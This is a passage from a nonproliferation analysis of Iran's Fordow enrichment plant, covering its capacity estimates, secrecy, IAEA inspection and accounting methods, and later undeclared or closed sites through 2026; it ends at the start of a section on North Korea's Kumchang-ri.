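- **Work for one bomb:** 25 kg of 93% uranium for an implosion weapon, which explosives squeeze inward to set off. Each kilogram takes 202 SWU starting from natural uranium, or 58 SWU starting from 5% uranium. These figures come from the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), who assumes that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.
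- **Work for one year of reactor fuel:** about 140,000 SWU for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

At 0.8 SWU each, 3,000 machines provide 2,400 SWU a year. Producing a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes 25 × 202 = 5,050 SWU, which would take the plant about 2.1 years. Starting from 5% uranium, it takes 25 × 58 = 1,450 SWU, or about seven months. The plant would need 58 years to produce one year's fuel for the reactor.

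The output of each machine is the least certain of these figures, and analysts argued about it through the autumn of 2009. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated 0.44 SWU per machine from the IAEA's measurements of the uranium entering and leaving the cascades at Natanz. Albright and Brannan considered even 0.6 to 0.7 too low, because some of the machines in the IAEA's count were probably broken or idle. They expected 1.0 to 1.5 from new machines at Fordow. They noted that daily production at Natanz had held steady from June to October 2009 while the number of machines enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Barzashka and Oelrich replied in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (2009) that this production figure came from Iran's own logbooks, which overstated output. By the IAEA's calibrated measurements, output per machine had risen only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU.

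The table applies the same calculation to low, middle and high estimates.

| Output per machine per year | Whole plant per year | One bomb from natural uranium | One bomb from 5% uranium | One year of reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 SWU (Barzashka and Oelrich) | 1,320 SWU | 3.8 years | 13 months | 106 years |
| 0.8 SWU (Iran Watch) | 2,400 SWU | 2.1 years | 7 months | 58 years |
| 1.5 SWU (Albright and Brannan's high figure) | 4,500 SWU | 1.1 years | 4 months | 31 years |

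The times also depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. An operator in a hurry can leave more, which uses more uranium but takes less enrichment work. Albright and Brannan assumed that Iran would do this and that a bomb might need as little as 15 kg, so they arrived at roughly one year for a bomb from natural uranium, close to the American estimate. But Iran's stock at Natanz was enriched to about 3.5%, not 5%, which would add about two months to the seven in the middle row.

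Iran would also have needed uranium that inspectors were not watching. They were monitoring both the low-enriched stock at Natanz and the plant at Isfahan that turned natural uranium into gas. Iran could have taken material from either, at the risk of discovery, or built a secret conversion plant as well.

### Was the plant too small to be civilian?

By every estimate in the table, Fordow would need decades to fuel a large reactor for one year but at most a few years to make material for a bomb. American officials took this, together with the secrecy, as a sign that the plant was meant to make bomb material. At the White House briefing, one of them said Natanz was an unattractive place to do that because inspectors would notice, and expelling them would give the plan away. The obvious alternative was a second plant that inspectors didn't know about. In its written Q&A, the government was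 more cautious. It estimated that Fordow could make about one weapon's worth of material a year and acknowledged that Iran could also use the plant for centrifuge research.

Iran replied that the plant was never meant to fuel a reactor. An unnamed political source quoted by Iran Watch called it a precaution to ensure that no enemy could interrupt Iran's nuclear work "even for a single second". The plant was a reasonable size for a backup. On 2 November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz, so 3,000 at Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of them.

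Natanz would also have failed the American test. At 0.8 SWU each, the machines running there in November 2009 would have needed about 44 years to make one year's reactor fuel. The US government noted in the Q&A that Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, enough to refuel its power reactor at Bushehr regularly. But at that rate, even 54,000 IR-1s would have needed more than three years to make one year's fuel, and Russia was already committed to supplying Bushehr. The numbers give good reason to doubt that either plant made commercial sense, but they don't show that Fordow had a different purpose from Natanz.

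Iran's other label for Fordow, a "pilot" plant, is harder to accept. Engineers use a pilot plant to test machines before building many of them, and Iran already had one at Natanz. In the autumn of 2009, the Natanz pilot plant was running a cascade of ten centrifuges and a few single machines. Fordow was designed for 3,000 centrifuges of a model already in full production, far more than anyone would need to test whether it worked.

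Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow was also too small for a weapons program, because it would need a year or more per bomb, which would give other countries plenty of time to react. They concluded that the plant made sense only with better centrifuges or as one of several similar sites. Iran soon announced plans for ten more enrichment plants.

They also showed why size is poor evidence of intent. Iran might have wanted a backup as insurance, so that some enrichment would survive an attack, or as a deterrent, so that nobody would think Natanz worth attacking. Other countries threatened Natanz because it could make bomb material. To deter them, the backup would have to be able to make bomb material too, even if Iran never intended to use it that way. A purely civilian program might therefore build a backup of the same size that a weapons program would want. This weakens the American inference,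 but also means Iran's neighbors had reason to worry about the plant even if everything Iran wrote about its purpose was true.

### Did the threat justify silence?

In the passages of the October letter that the IAEA published, Iran cited the threat of attack to explain why it had built the plant and put it in a mountain, but not why it had kept quiet about it. Its officials argued instead that under the original Code 3.1 they had owed no earlier notice. There is still a reasonable security argument for silence.

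A backup site becomes another target if the attacker knows about it. If Iran had reported Fordow in 2007, foreign air forces would have had two more years to study the tunnel entrances and power supply, and could have struck before workers finished fitting out the halls. The IAEA cannot defend a site. Iran also could not count on a good record with inspectors to protect it, since Israel had bombed Osirak while Iraq was in good standing with them.

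The IAEA's confidentiality rules, which are usually cited in reply, would have helped protect the layout of the tunnels but done less to hide the plant's existence. The IAEA marked its November 2009 report on Fordow "For official use only", and the Board released it to the public eleven days later. The report gave the plant's rough location, the number of cascades and the state of construction. The release did little harm, because three heads of government had already announced the plant. But the Board's members, including the United States, receive such reports even when they are not made public, so Iran had good reason to expect that the countries it feared would soon know about any plant it declared.

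Even so, keeping the plant secret would have added little to the protection the mountain already gave. Rock protects a plant just as well after an attacker learns its location, which is the main reason to build inside a mountain. Secrecy might have made the plant somewhat safer during construction, but Iran gave up that secrecy in September 2009, when the plant was unfinished and the threat of attack remained. Either Iran no longer thought secrecy was essential, or it believed others had already found the plant.

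A secret backup plant can serve as insurance if Natanz is attacked, but it cannot deter an attacker who does not know it exists. Iran could have announced that it had a protected backup without revealing the location, but it did not do that either.

Barzashka and Oelrich argued that Iran would have lowered the risk of attack more by being open with the IAEA than by burying and dispersing its plants. Osirak is a counterexample, since Israel bombed it even though inspectors knew about it. But Israel also bombed an undeclared building in Syria that inspectors didn't know about. Both sites were above ground, so while two cases can't settle much, they support building underground more than they support hiding a site from inspectors.

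Iran's silence hid the site from inspectors better than from likely attackers. The CIA was already watching the mountain in 2006, though it was not yet sure what Iran was building there. Iran told the IAEA nothing about the site until September 2009.

The most serious objection is that fear of attack would justify keeping any number of plants secret. Iran's letter described Fordow as one of several contingency centers, an admission Ford highlighted. If the threat justified hiding an enrichment plant in one of them, it would equally justify hiding plants in the others. Almost any state with a powerful enemy could make the same argument, whether it was protecting reactor fuel or a bomb program, and inspectors would have no way to tell which. Iran's fear was a good reason to build the plant under rock and to ask the IAEA to handle the details with care, but not to hide the plant from the IAEA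 altogether.

### The "zone of immunity"

By early 2012 Iran had declared Fordow, inspectors were visiting it, and enrichment there had begun. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, then made an argument against the plant that did not depend on secrecy. At the Davos forum in January he warned that Iran was drifting into an "immunity zone" where practically no surgical strike could stop it, according to AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Would We Know If Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* quotes Barak's fuller definition, in which more sites, more centrifuges, more enriched uranium and better protection could bring Iran to a point "beyond which Israel might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation."

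RUSI's analyst complained that people who used the phrase rarely distinguished carefully between these activities. More centrifuges and a larger stock of enriched uranium shorten the time Iran would need to make bomb material, but only hardening Fordow directly improves its ability to withstand an attack.

If Iran had expelled the inspectors and begun turning 5% uranium into bomb material, the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009, at 0.8 SWU each, could have made enough for one bomb in about two and a half months. Fordow's 3,000 would have needed seven months at the same rate. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that Iran would therefore choose Natanz, because speed would matter most once others had noticed. Albright and Brannan thought Iran would expect discovery and want a plant that could survive the response. Other countries could use the two and a half months to bomb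 Natanz. They would have longer to respond at Fordow, but the extra time would be of little military use to a country whose bombs could not reach the centrifuges.

Inspections work partly by giving warning, and a warning is more useful if someone can act on it. Inspectors can still see a violation at a deeply buried plant, but the depth can limit what other states can do about it. Building underground has this drawback even if the plant is declared.

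Barak's argument has limits, though. Other states can respond with sanctions or negotiations, which work as well against a buried plant as against one on the surface. The argument also treats all protection from attack as a problem, including protection from an unlawful attack like the one the Security Council condemned in 1981. And it supports using force earlier. Barak accepted that Iran's supreme leader had not yet ordered a bomb, but he worried that if Israel waited for that order, it might no longer be able to act. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts how he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu repeatedly signaled in 2011 and 2012 that Israel might soon attack on its own for this reason.

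When a plant becomes immune to attack also depends on who might attack it. The United States had a heavier bomb than Israel, so it could wait longer. In 2012 the two governments could therefore disagree about how much time was left even if they agreed on how deep Fordow was and what inspectors had found there.

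## What could inspectors see at Fordow once it was declared?

Barak worried that bombs might not reach the plant through the rock, but inspectors could enter because Iran let them in through the tunnels. They first visited Fordow in October 2009 and last visited on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. If depth hinders verification, the record of those years should include things that inspectors missed, or noticed late, because the plant was underground.

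### How inspectors watched the plant

After the first visit, the IAEA told Iran that it would check Fordow's design regularly, with the next check a month later. The repeat visits let inspectors count centrifuges as Iran installed them. In October 2011 the IAEA found two cascades with 174 centrifuges each, still without power or cooling, and 64 centrifuges in a third. By August 2012 Iran had filled one of the plant's two halls with eight cascades and was running four of them. The other hall held four complete cascades and part of a fifth.

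Inspectors also tracked the first uranium brought into Fordow. On 17 October 2011 Iran moved two cylinders of uranium gas there from Natanz. The large one held low-enriched uranium to feed the cascades, and the small one held depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment, to condition the pipes. Both carried IAEA seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors removed the seal from the small cylinder a week later, when Iran attached it to the feeding station, and arranged to do the same with the large one on 8 November. Once the plant was running, seals and cameras covered the cascades, the stations where gas enters and leaves them, and nearly all the uranium, according to the IAEA's August 2012 report.

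Enrichment plants leak microscopic particles of uranium, which settle on surfaces. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with cloth, and a laboratory measures how enriched the particles are. Up to April 2011, the samples from Fordow contained a few particles of depleted uranium but no enriched uranium. That fits Iran's statement that it had not yet started the plant. Such samples can reveal that someone has made more highly enriched uranium than the state declared, but not how much of it.

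The IAEA can give as little as two hours' notice of an unannounced inspection. When Iran began enriching uranium to 20% at the Natanz pilot plant in 2010, it agreed to two such inspections a month, plus monthly checks of the uranium and the plant's design, as the IAEA reported that May. Inspectors later made monthly uranium checks and unannounced visits at Fordow too.

Inspectors also checked Iran's accounts of the uranium. The table gives Iran's estimates for two periods in 2023, in kilograms of uranium gas. The estimates come from the May and September issues of the IAEA's quarterly report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

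| Uranium gas at Fordow | 12 February to 12 May | 13 May to 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Fed in, up to 5% | 775.0 kg | 643.7 kg |
| Product, up to 60% | 22.9 kg | 13.2 kg |
| Product, up to 20% | 53.6 kg | 63.3 kg |
| Waste, up to 2% | 697.9 kg | 562.4 kg |
| Fed in but not enriched | 0.7 kg | 4.9 kg |
| Total accounted for | 775.1 kg | 643.8 kg |

The totals match to within 0.1 kg. Weight alone doesn't show how enriched the gas is, so the uranium-235 has to balance as well. If every stream from February to May was at the top of its enrichment range, about 26 kg of uranium-235 went in and about 26 kg came out. The percentages are upper limits, so the match is partly luck. But if Iran had secretly drawn off several kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, the other streams would have been missing nearly that much uranium-235.

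Iran could invent figures that balance, so inspectors also check the product themselves. By their figures, Fordow made 23.6 kg of gas enriched to 60% between 13 February and 14 May, while Iran estimated 22.9 kg for almost the same period. From then until 18 August they verified another 13.2 kg, which matched Iran's estimate. None of these methods depends on how deep underground the plant is.

### From 5% to 20%

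Iran changed the plant's declared purpose three times in just over two years. In October 2009 it declared that Fordow would enrich uranium up to 5%. In September 2010 it added research and development. In June 2011 it changed the enrichment level to 20%, and in January 2012 it declared both 20% and 5%. Salehi, by then foreign minister, publicly announced the move to 20%. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to start enrichment at Fordow* (2011), he said Iran would transfer this work from Natanz. Iran said the 20% uranium would fuel research reactors.

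Iran started feeding uranium gas into the first cascades on 14 December 2011. By 12 August 2012 it had made about 65 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and inspectors had verified the 50 kg it had removed from the process.

Iran reported these changes, so inspectors knew what the plant was making. But Iran had presented the plant as a backup for Natanz, and it was now making a product much closer to bomb material. In August 2012 the IAEA was still asking why. Inspectors could confirm that the plant matched its latest declaration, but not whether Iran had planned the change from the start. They would have had the same difficulty at a plant on the surface.

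In 2012, swipe samples from Fordow revealed uranium particles enriched to 27%. Iranian officials called this a technical fluke, and in DW's *Iran expands atomic program* Fitzpatrick agreed that it was "probably a technical glitch". Cascades can overshoot their intended enrichment level when operators start them up, and the IAEA had already attributed some particles above 5% at Natanz to this effect. On 11 April 2012, Iran disconnected the cylinder that collected Fordow's product, and the IAEA measured its contents at 19.2%. By August the IAEA had judged Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with its own assessment.

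### The 2015 deal

An interim agreement brought extra monitoring in early 2014. The IAEA (2014) reported that in February the head of its safeguards department toured Fordow and got managed access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges.

In July 2015 Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear program. Fordow then held about 3,000 centrifuges, of which 700 were enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Under the deal's text and its access rules, Iran accepted these terms for the plant:

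- For 15 years, Iran would do no enrichment or enrichment research at Fordow and keep no nuclear material there.
- For the same period, it would keep at most 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, enough for six cascades of 174, all in one hall.
- It would modify two cascades that had never held uranium gas to produce stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements.
- It would turn the plant into a nuclear, physics and technology center and encourage foreign researchers to take part.
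- It would let inspectors in on any day they asked.

Annex I of the deal banned enrichment at Fordow for 15 years from 16 January 2016, the day the deal took effect, so the ban would have lasted until January 2031.

These terms simplified the inspectors' work. At a working enrichment plant, they have to tell permitted uranium from forbidden uranium, which requires measurements and laboratory analysis. With all nuclear material banned, a single cylinder of uranium gas in the tunnels would have been a violation.

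The deal let Iran keep enriching uranium at Natanz, the larger plant, but not at Fordow. Barak's worry explains this difference better than visibility does, since inspectors could see into both plants. If Iran broke the deal, it would have to do so at Natanz, which other countries could bomb more easily, or first bring uranium back into Fordow, where inspectors would notice it.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments in stages, and in November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow. On 31 December 2020 it told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20% there, as a new Iranian law required, and started four days later.

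On 20 November 2022 Iran declared that it would also enrich uranium to 60% at Fordow, by linking two cascades of a more advanced centrifuge, the IR-6. Inspectors who came two days later found the linked cascades already running. The IAEA reminded Iran that it had to report such changes early enough for inspectors to adapt. On 25 November the agency told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

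### The undeclared change of January 2023

Inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow on 16 January 2023. Iran said its operators changed the links between the two IR-6 cascades later that day. The inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January and noticed that the cascades were connected in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared, the IAEA reported on 1 February.

Each cascade had 166 machines, and one had modified piping that made it easier to change how the cascade operated. Iran had declared that the 60% product would come out of the cascade without the modified piping, but it now came out of the other one. The cascades still took in uranium enriched to 5%, and the declared product was still 60%.

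On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that making the change without first declaring it was inconsistent with Article 45 of the safeguards agreement. This complaint had a stronger legal basis than the one about Fordow's late declaration, because it rested on the agreement itself, which Iran's parliament had ratified, rather than on the Subsidiary Arrangements.

On 22 January, inspectors took swipe samples at the product sampling point. The laboratory found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapon grade. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred", either when it started making 60% enriched uranium in November or when operators replaced the feed cylinder.

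Daily Maverick (2023) reported that such spikes can be accidental but that this one was relatively large. It was also larger than the 2012 overshoot. Centrifuges multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, so comparing ratios is fairer than comparing percentages. The 2012 overshoot, from 20% to 27%, multiplied the ratio by about 1.5, and this one, from 60% to 83.7%, multiplied it by about 3.4. The IR-6 centrifuge separates the isotopes more strongly than the IR-1, which may explain some of the difference.

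The more serious possibility was that Iran had deliberately made near-weapon-grade uranium and removed it. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected the 60% product since November, and the laboratory found that the contents were still enriched to no more than 60%. The two cascades had also made only a small amount. The IAEA reported that they had produced 19.2 kg of 60% gas by 13 February. That gas contains about 13 kg of uranium, of which just under 8 kg is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

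Between 22 February and 19 March, Iran gave the IAEA operating data, which the IAEA compared with its own measurements. On 30 March the IAEA wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%, but it would not rule out diversion until it had completed its annual check of all the plant's uranium, which it did in late April and early May. In September it reported that it had accepted Iran's explanation and had found no indication of diversion in the initial results of the annual check.

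This conclusion doesn't prove that the spike was an accident. If operators had deliberately made a few grams at 83.7% to test the cascades, then let the gas mix with the rest, the cylinder would still have measured about 60%. The evidence against large-scale production is much stronger, because that would have required much more uranium-235.

The IAEA told Iran on 1 February that it would step up its inspections at Fordow again, and Iran agreed on 23 February. Iran also updated its design declaration, on 25 January according to the report of 1 February, though later reports mention only an update of 25 February. On 6 June inspectors confirmed that Iran had gone back to the earlier arrangement. From early June, Iran cut its production of uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow by about two-thirds.

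Inspectors therefore took five days to find a change in the piping inside a mountain. The delay came from the gap between visits. It would have been the same in a building on the surface, where a roof would also have hidden the pipes from satellites. At that winter's average rate, the cascades would have made less than 1 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in five days. Iran had about 87.5 kg of it, but about 70 kg was at Isfahan, under seals or cameras. By June 2025 Iran had about five times as much, so a five-day delay would have been more dangerous.

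### What Iran withdrew in February 2021

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring. Regular inspections at Fordow continued because the safeguards agreement itself requires them at declared plants. The table shows when inspectors last verified parts of the program before the June 2025 strikes, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

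| Part of the program | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant | 11 June 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Main Natanz enrichment plant | 27 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 | February 2021 |

Inspectors could no longer enter Fordow on any day they asked or verify the uranium inside the running cascades, so their figure for Iran's total stock relied in small part on Iran's own estimates. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove the remaining monitoring equipment installed under the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. The only device that measured enrichment continuously was at Natanz, not Fordow.

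Inspectors lost more visibility outside Fordow, at the places that would have to supply a secret plant. The IAEA had monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, but after February 2021 it could not view the recordings, and from June 2022 there were none. It warned that Iran might have made far more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. In May 2023 it put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan, but again could not view the footage. It also no longer knew how much uranium ore concentrate Iran was producing.

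Secret plants also became harder to find. Without the Additional Protocol, inspectors could not make complementary-access visits to places Iran had not declared. Iran had also stopped applying the modified code, so it no longer sent early designs for new plants. The IAEA noted in June 2026 that it had received none for the new reactors Iran had publicly announced. Inspectors at Fordow could count every centrifuge in both halls, but they did not know how many more Iran had built or where it kept them.

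### What the rock did hide

Satellite images of Fordow show the tunnel entrances and the buildings outside, but not the centrifuge cascades underground. Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab, which makes a form of water that some reactors need, is above ground. After February 2021 Iran didn't let the IAEA monitor the plant's output, but the IAEA could still tell from commercial satellite images that it was operating.

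That is a real but limited disadvantage. A satellite may show whether a factory above ground is working, but it can't measure enrichment through the roof. While inspectors were visiting Fordow, they had little need for satellite images. The images mattered more before Iran declared the plant, and they would matter again if inspections stopped.

On 12 June 2025, two days after the last inspection, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would replace the six IR-1 cascades in one hall with IR-6s and start enriching uranium to 20% in the other, which had so far enriched only to 5%. The IAEA asked for details the same day so that it could put safeguards in place before the work began. Without access to the halls, the IAEA could not reliably tell whether Iran had made these changes.

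## How has the IAEA treated sites that were undeclared, or declared but closed to it?

Fordow was both buried and declared late, so its history alone can't show which troubled the IAEA more. Other sites help separate the two factors. Inspectors visited the buried halls at Natanz for more than twenty years. Iran also did undeclared nuclear work in ordinary surface buildings, and in 2025 it declared an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen.

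### Natanz, exposed and then inspected

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Satellite pictures from that September showed large halls in open pits, which Iran later covered with concrete and earth. The IAEA asked Iran about the site the same month. Iran agreed to a visit in October but postponed it until February 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, saw a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges in place and the unfinished halls of a much larger plant.

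Iran had not clearly broken a rule by building Natanz without telling the IAEA. Under the original Code 3.1, which still applied, the deadline for submitting a plant's design depended on when nuclear material would first arrive. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June 2003, so it would have owed the design in late December 2002, four months after the exiles exposed the site. Four days after ElBaradei's visit, Iran accepted the modified code, which required it to report future plants earlier. Inspectors then put Natanz under the usual measurements, seals and cameras. The Board later objected to enrichment at the plant that the Security Council had told Iran to suspend, not to the depth of the halls.

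The clearer violation was above ground, at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused for months to let inspectors take samples there, and refitted the building before allowing it. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges in the workshop with undeclared uranium gas. This was one of the failures that led the Board to find Iran non-compliant for the first time, in 2005.

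### The undeclared locations behind the 2025 finding

The Board made its second finding on 12 June 2025, after a dispute that began in 2019, when the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities. According to the IAEA (2025), it relied on Article 69 of the safeguards agreement, which requires a state to clarify its reports on request, and Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, which covers questions and inconsistencies. Inspectors used the protocol's complementary access to visit three of the four places in 2019 and 2020. They lost that access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the protocol.

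The table draws on Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), which combines a summary of the IAEA's findings with their own knowledge of the sites.

| Location | What it was | When Iran cleared it | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Former headquarters of the weapons program, where Iran made neutron sources to start a bomb's chain reaction | 2003–2004 | Nothing: by June 2004 the clearance was too thorough for sampling |
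| Varamin | Small pilot plant for uranium conversion | 2004 | Man-made uranium particles, in 2020 |
| Marivan | Outdoor range for testing high explosives | 2019–2021 | Man-made uranium particles, in 2020 |
| Turquzabad | Open-air warehouse in Tehran for equipment and material | 2018–2019 | Man-made uranium particles, in 2019 |

None of the four sites was an underground plant. The closest was a control bunker at Marivan, which inspectors could not enter when they visited and Iran later demolished.

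Turquzabad shows that a site can be concealed without being underground if nobody knows where to look. When Iran closed the Varamin plant, it sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and packed it into shipping containers. The IAEA concluded that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Satellites photographed containers coming and going for most of that time, but the images couldn't show what was inside them. The IAEA did not get into the yard until Iran had removed the containers, and it still doesn't know where they went.

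Undeclared work can also take place inside a declared building. At the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, which are on Iran's list of declared facilities, Iran secretly made about 10 kg of uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA believes that some of it went into the neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian, and it cannot account for all the rest.

In June 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the places where inspectors found particles had been part of a "structured" nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), made a narrower finding, that Iran was in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material and activities. Iran maintained that it had declared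 everything it was required to, but it had not given a technically credible explanation for the particles, and it had cleaned the sites.

The Board also wrote of "activities consistent with concealment efforts, including extensive sanitization and the provision of inaccurate explanations". The IAEA's glossary uses the word "concealment" in a similar way. In the resolution, the Board objects to Iran's refusal to apply the modified code and to its growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but does not mention Fordow or any tunnel.

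Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported, which leaves 19 of the 35 in favor. Albright and colleagues had urged the Board to send the case to the Security Council. The Board found that the matter fell within the Council's competence but put off deciding when to report it and what the report would say. According to the IAEA, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, on 10 June 2026 to express regret that Iran had not remedied the non-compliance in a year, and again left the timing of a report open. Non-compliance is the most serious finding the Board can make about a state's safeguards, but inspectors have so far received no answers as a result of it.

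### The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant

On the day of the 2025 vote, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it "intends to establish" a new enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP), at the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company. Iran added that inspectors could examine the design questionnaire at the plant. The IAEA replied at once that it would come the next day to read the design and check the building against it, and Iran agreed. Israel began its attack on 13 June, and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

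The safeguards agreement allows sensitive design documents to be shown at the plant, so the offer to do this was not necessarily an evasion. But it left the IAEA with no drawings when the visit fell through, only the names of the plant and a company site. At Fordow in 2009, by contrast, inspectors had a preliminary questionnaire within four weeks of Iran's letter and were inside the plant within six.

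The IAEA tried to arrange the visit again on 6 February 2026. Iran answered the same day that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that it was untenable to expect normal safeguards. On 18 February the IAEA proposed that its staff first read the design elsewhere, for example at the atomic energy organization's headquarters in Tehran, and visit the plant afterwards if possible. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The attack makes Iran's fear of revealing the plant's location easier to understand, but the IAEA holds, as it had told Iran on 3 February, that a state cannot make safeguards conditional on the end of a threat.

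By November 2026, seventeen months after declaring its Isfahan enrichment plant, Iran still had not shown the IAEA the design, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the IAEA told its member states that month that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. The IAEA also could not confirm Iran's statement that the plant had been bombed.

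The enrichment plant, IFEP, is probably underground. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though one senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown. The IAEA knows these tunnels because four declared facilities at Isfahan, which convert uranium and make fuel, stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. In February 2026 satellite images showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic at an entrance. It asked to check the design and contents of the parts of the complex that belong to the four facilities. Iran refused this request and the visit to IFEP in the same letter.

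The IAEA lists parts of the tunnel complex as annexes to declared facilities. Another part may hold IFEP, a declared plant that nobody from the IAEA has seen, and the rest may hold nothing nuclear at all. The IAEA therefore knows much more about some declared areas than others. Inspectors have years of records from before the strikes for the storage areas, but only a letter for IFEP.

It is also doubtful that Iran declared IFEP on time. DW reported that Iran presented a new enrichment site as its response to the Board's resolution. But Iran could hardly have chosen a site and completed a design questionnaire in the hours after the vote. It had probably decided to build some time earlier, which would make the letter late under the modified code but perhaps not under the original one. The same dispute arose over Fordow sixteen years earlier, in 2009, but inspectors were able to visit that site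 and examine its piping.

The IAEA's wording suggests that, of the closed sites, IFEP worries it most. In February 2026 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) described the closure of all the bombed facilities as a matter of proliferation concern, but singled out IFEP because Iran had never let inspectors in since declaring it. Inspectors knew nothing about IFEP, whereas they had visited Fordow, which was also closed and was under a mountain, two days before IFEP was declared and knew what it had contained before the bombing.

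Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites regardless of their depth. By late February 2026, it had admitted them to none of these sites, including the conversion and fuel plants on the surface at Isfahan. It had admitted them at least once to 12 of the 13 facilities that were not bombed; the other was a power plant in early construction.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has been tunneling into Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, a mountain near Natanz that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. The project dates to 2020, when an explosion wrecked the centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. Grossi later recalled Iran saying it would "put everything in tunnels, inside a mountain", safe from attack (quoted in Berman, 2026, *IAEA says nuclear watchdog has observed construction at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*).

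In April 2025 Grossi told reporters that the IAEA had asked Iran what the tunnels were for and that Iran had answered that it was none of the agency's business. As a matter of law, that answer may be right or wrong depending on what is inside:

- If the tunnels hold only a workshop for assembling centrifuges, there is no nuclear material in them and the safeguards agreement does not require Iran to declare them. The Additional Protocol would, but Iran no longer applies it.
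- If Iran has decided to put an enrichment plant there, it already owes the IAEA the design under the modified code, but perhaps not yet under the original one.
- If Iran has moved uranium there from a declared facility, it had to tell the IAEA under the safeguards agreement itself, and neither version of Code 3.1 makes any difference.

The IAEA can't tell which of these applies without entering the site or getting an answer. Its June 2026 list of Iran's 22 declared facilities has two entries for Natanz (the main enrichment plant and the pilot plant) and none for the mountain. Even a special inspection would need Iran's consent.

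Satellite images are the only regular source of information, and they show a great deal of work. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. In July, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported that images had shown activity there while Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow were mostly quiet. Berman reported that Western intelligence regards the mountain as a likely store for nuclear material. In September, Grossi confirmed movement around the site but had no "concrete information" about what was going on inside.

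US President Donald Trump threatened in September to strike the mountain, and the American military is developing a new bunker buster for the purpose, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi*. The thickness of the rock is a problem for the bomb's designers, but the IAEA's problem is that Iran won't tell it what the tunnels are for, and it would have the same problem with a closed building above ground.

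### Kumchang-ri, the tunnel that turned out to be empty

In August 1998, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground construction project in North Korea. The site, at Kumchang-ri, was about 40 km from the country's nuclear center at Yongbyon. Some American officials suspected it was meant to house a reactor or a plant to separate plutonium, the other material used in bombs.

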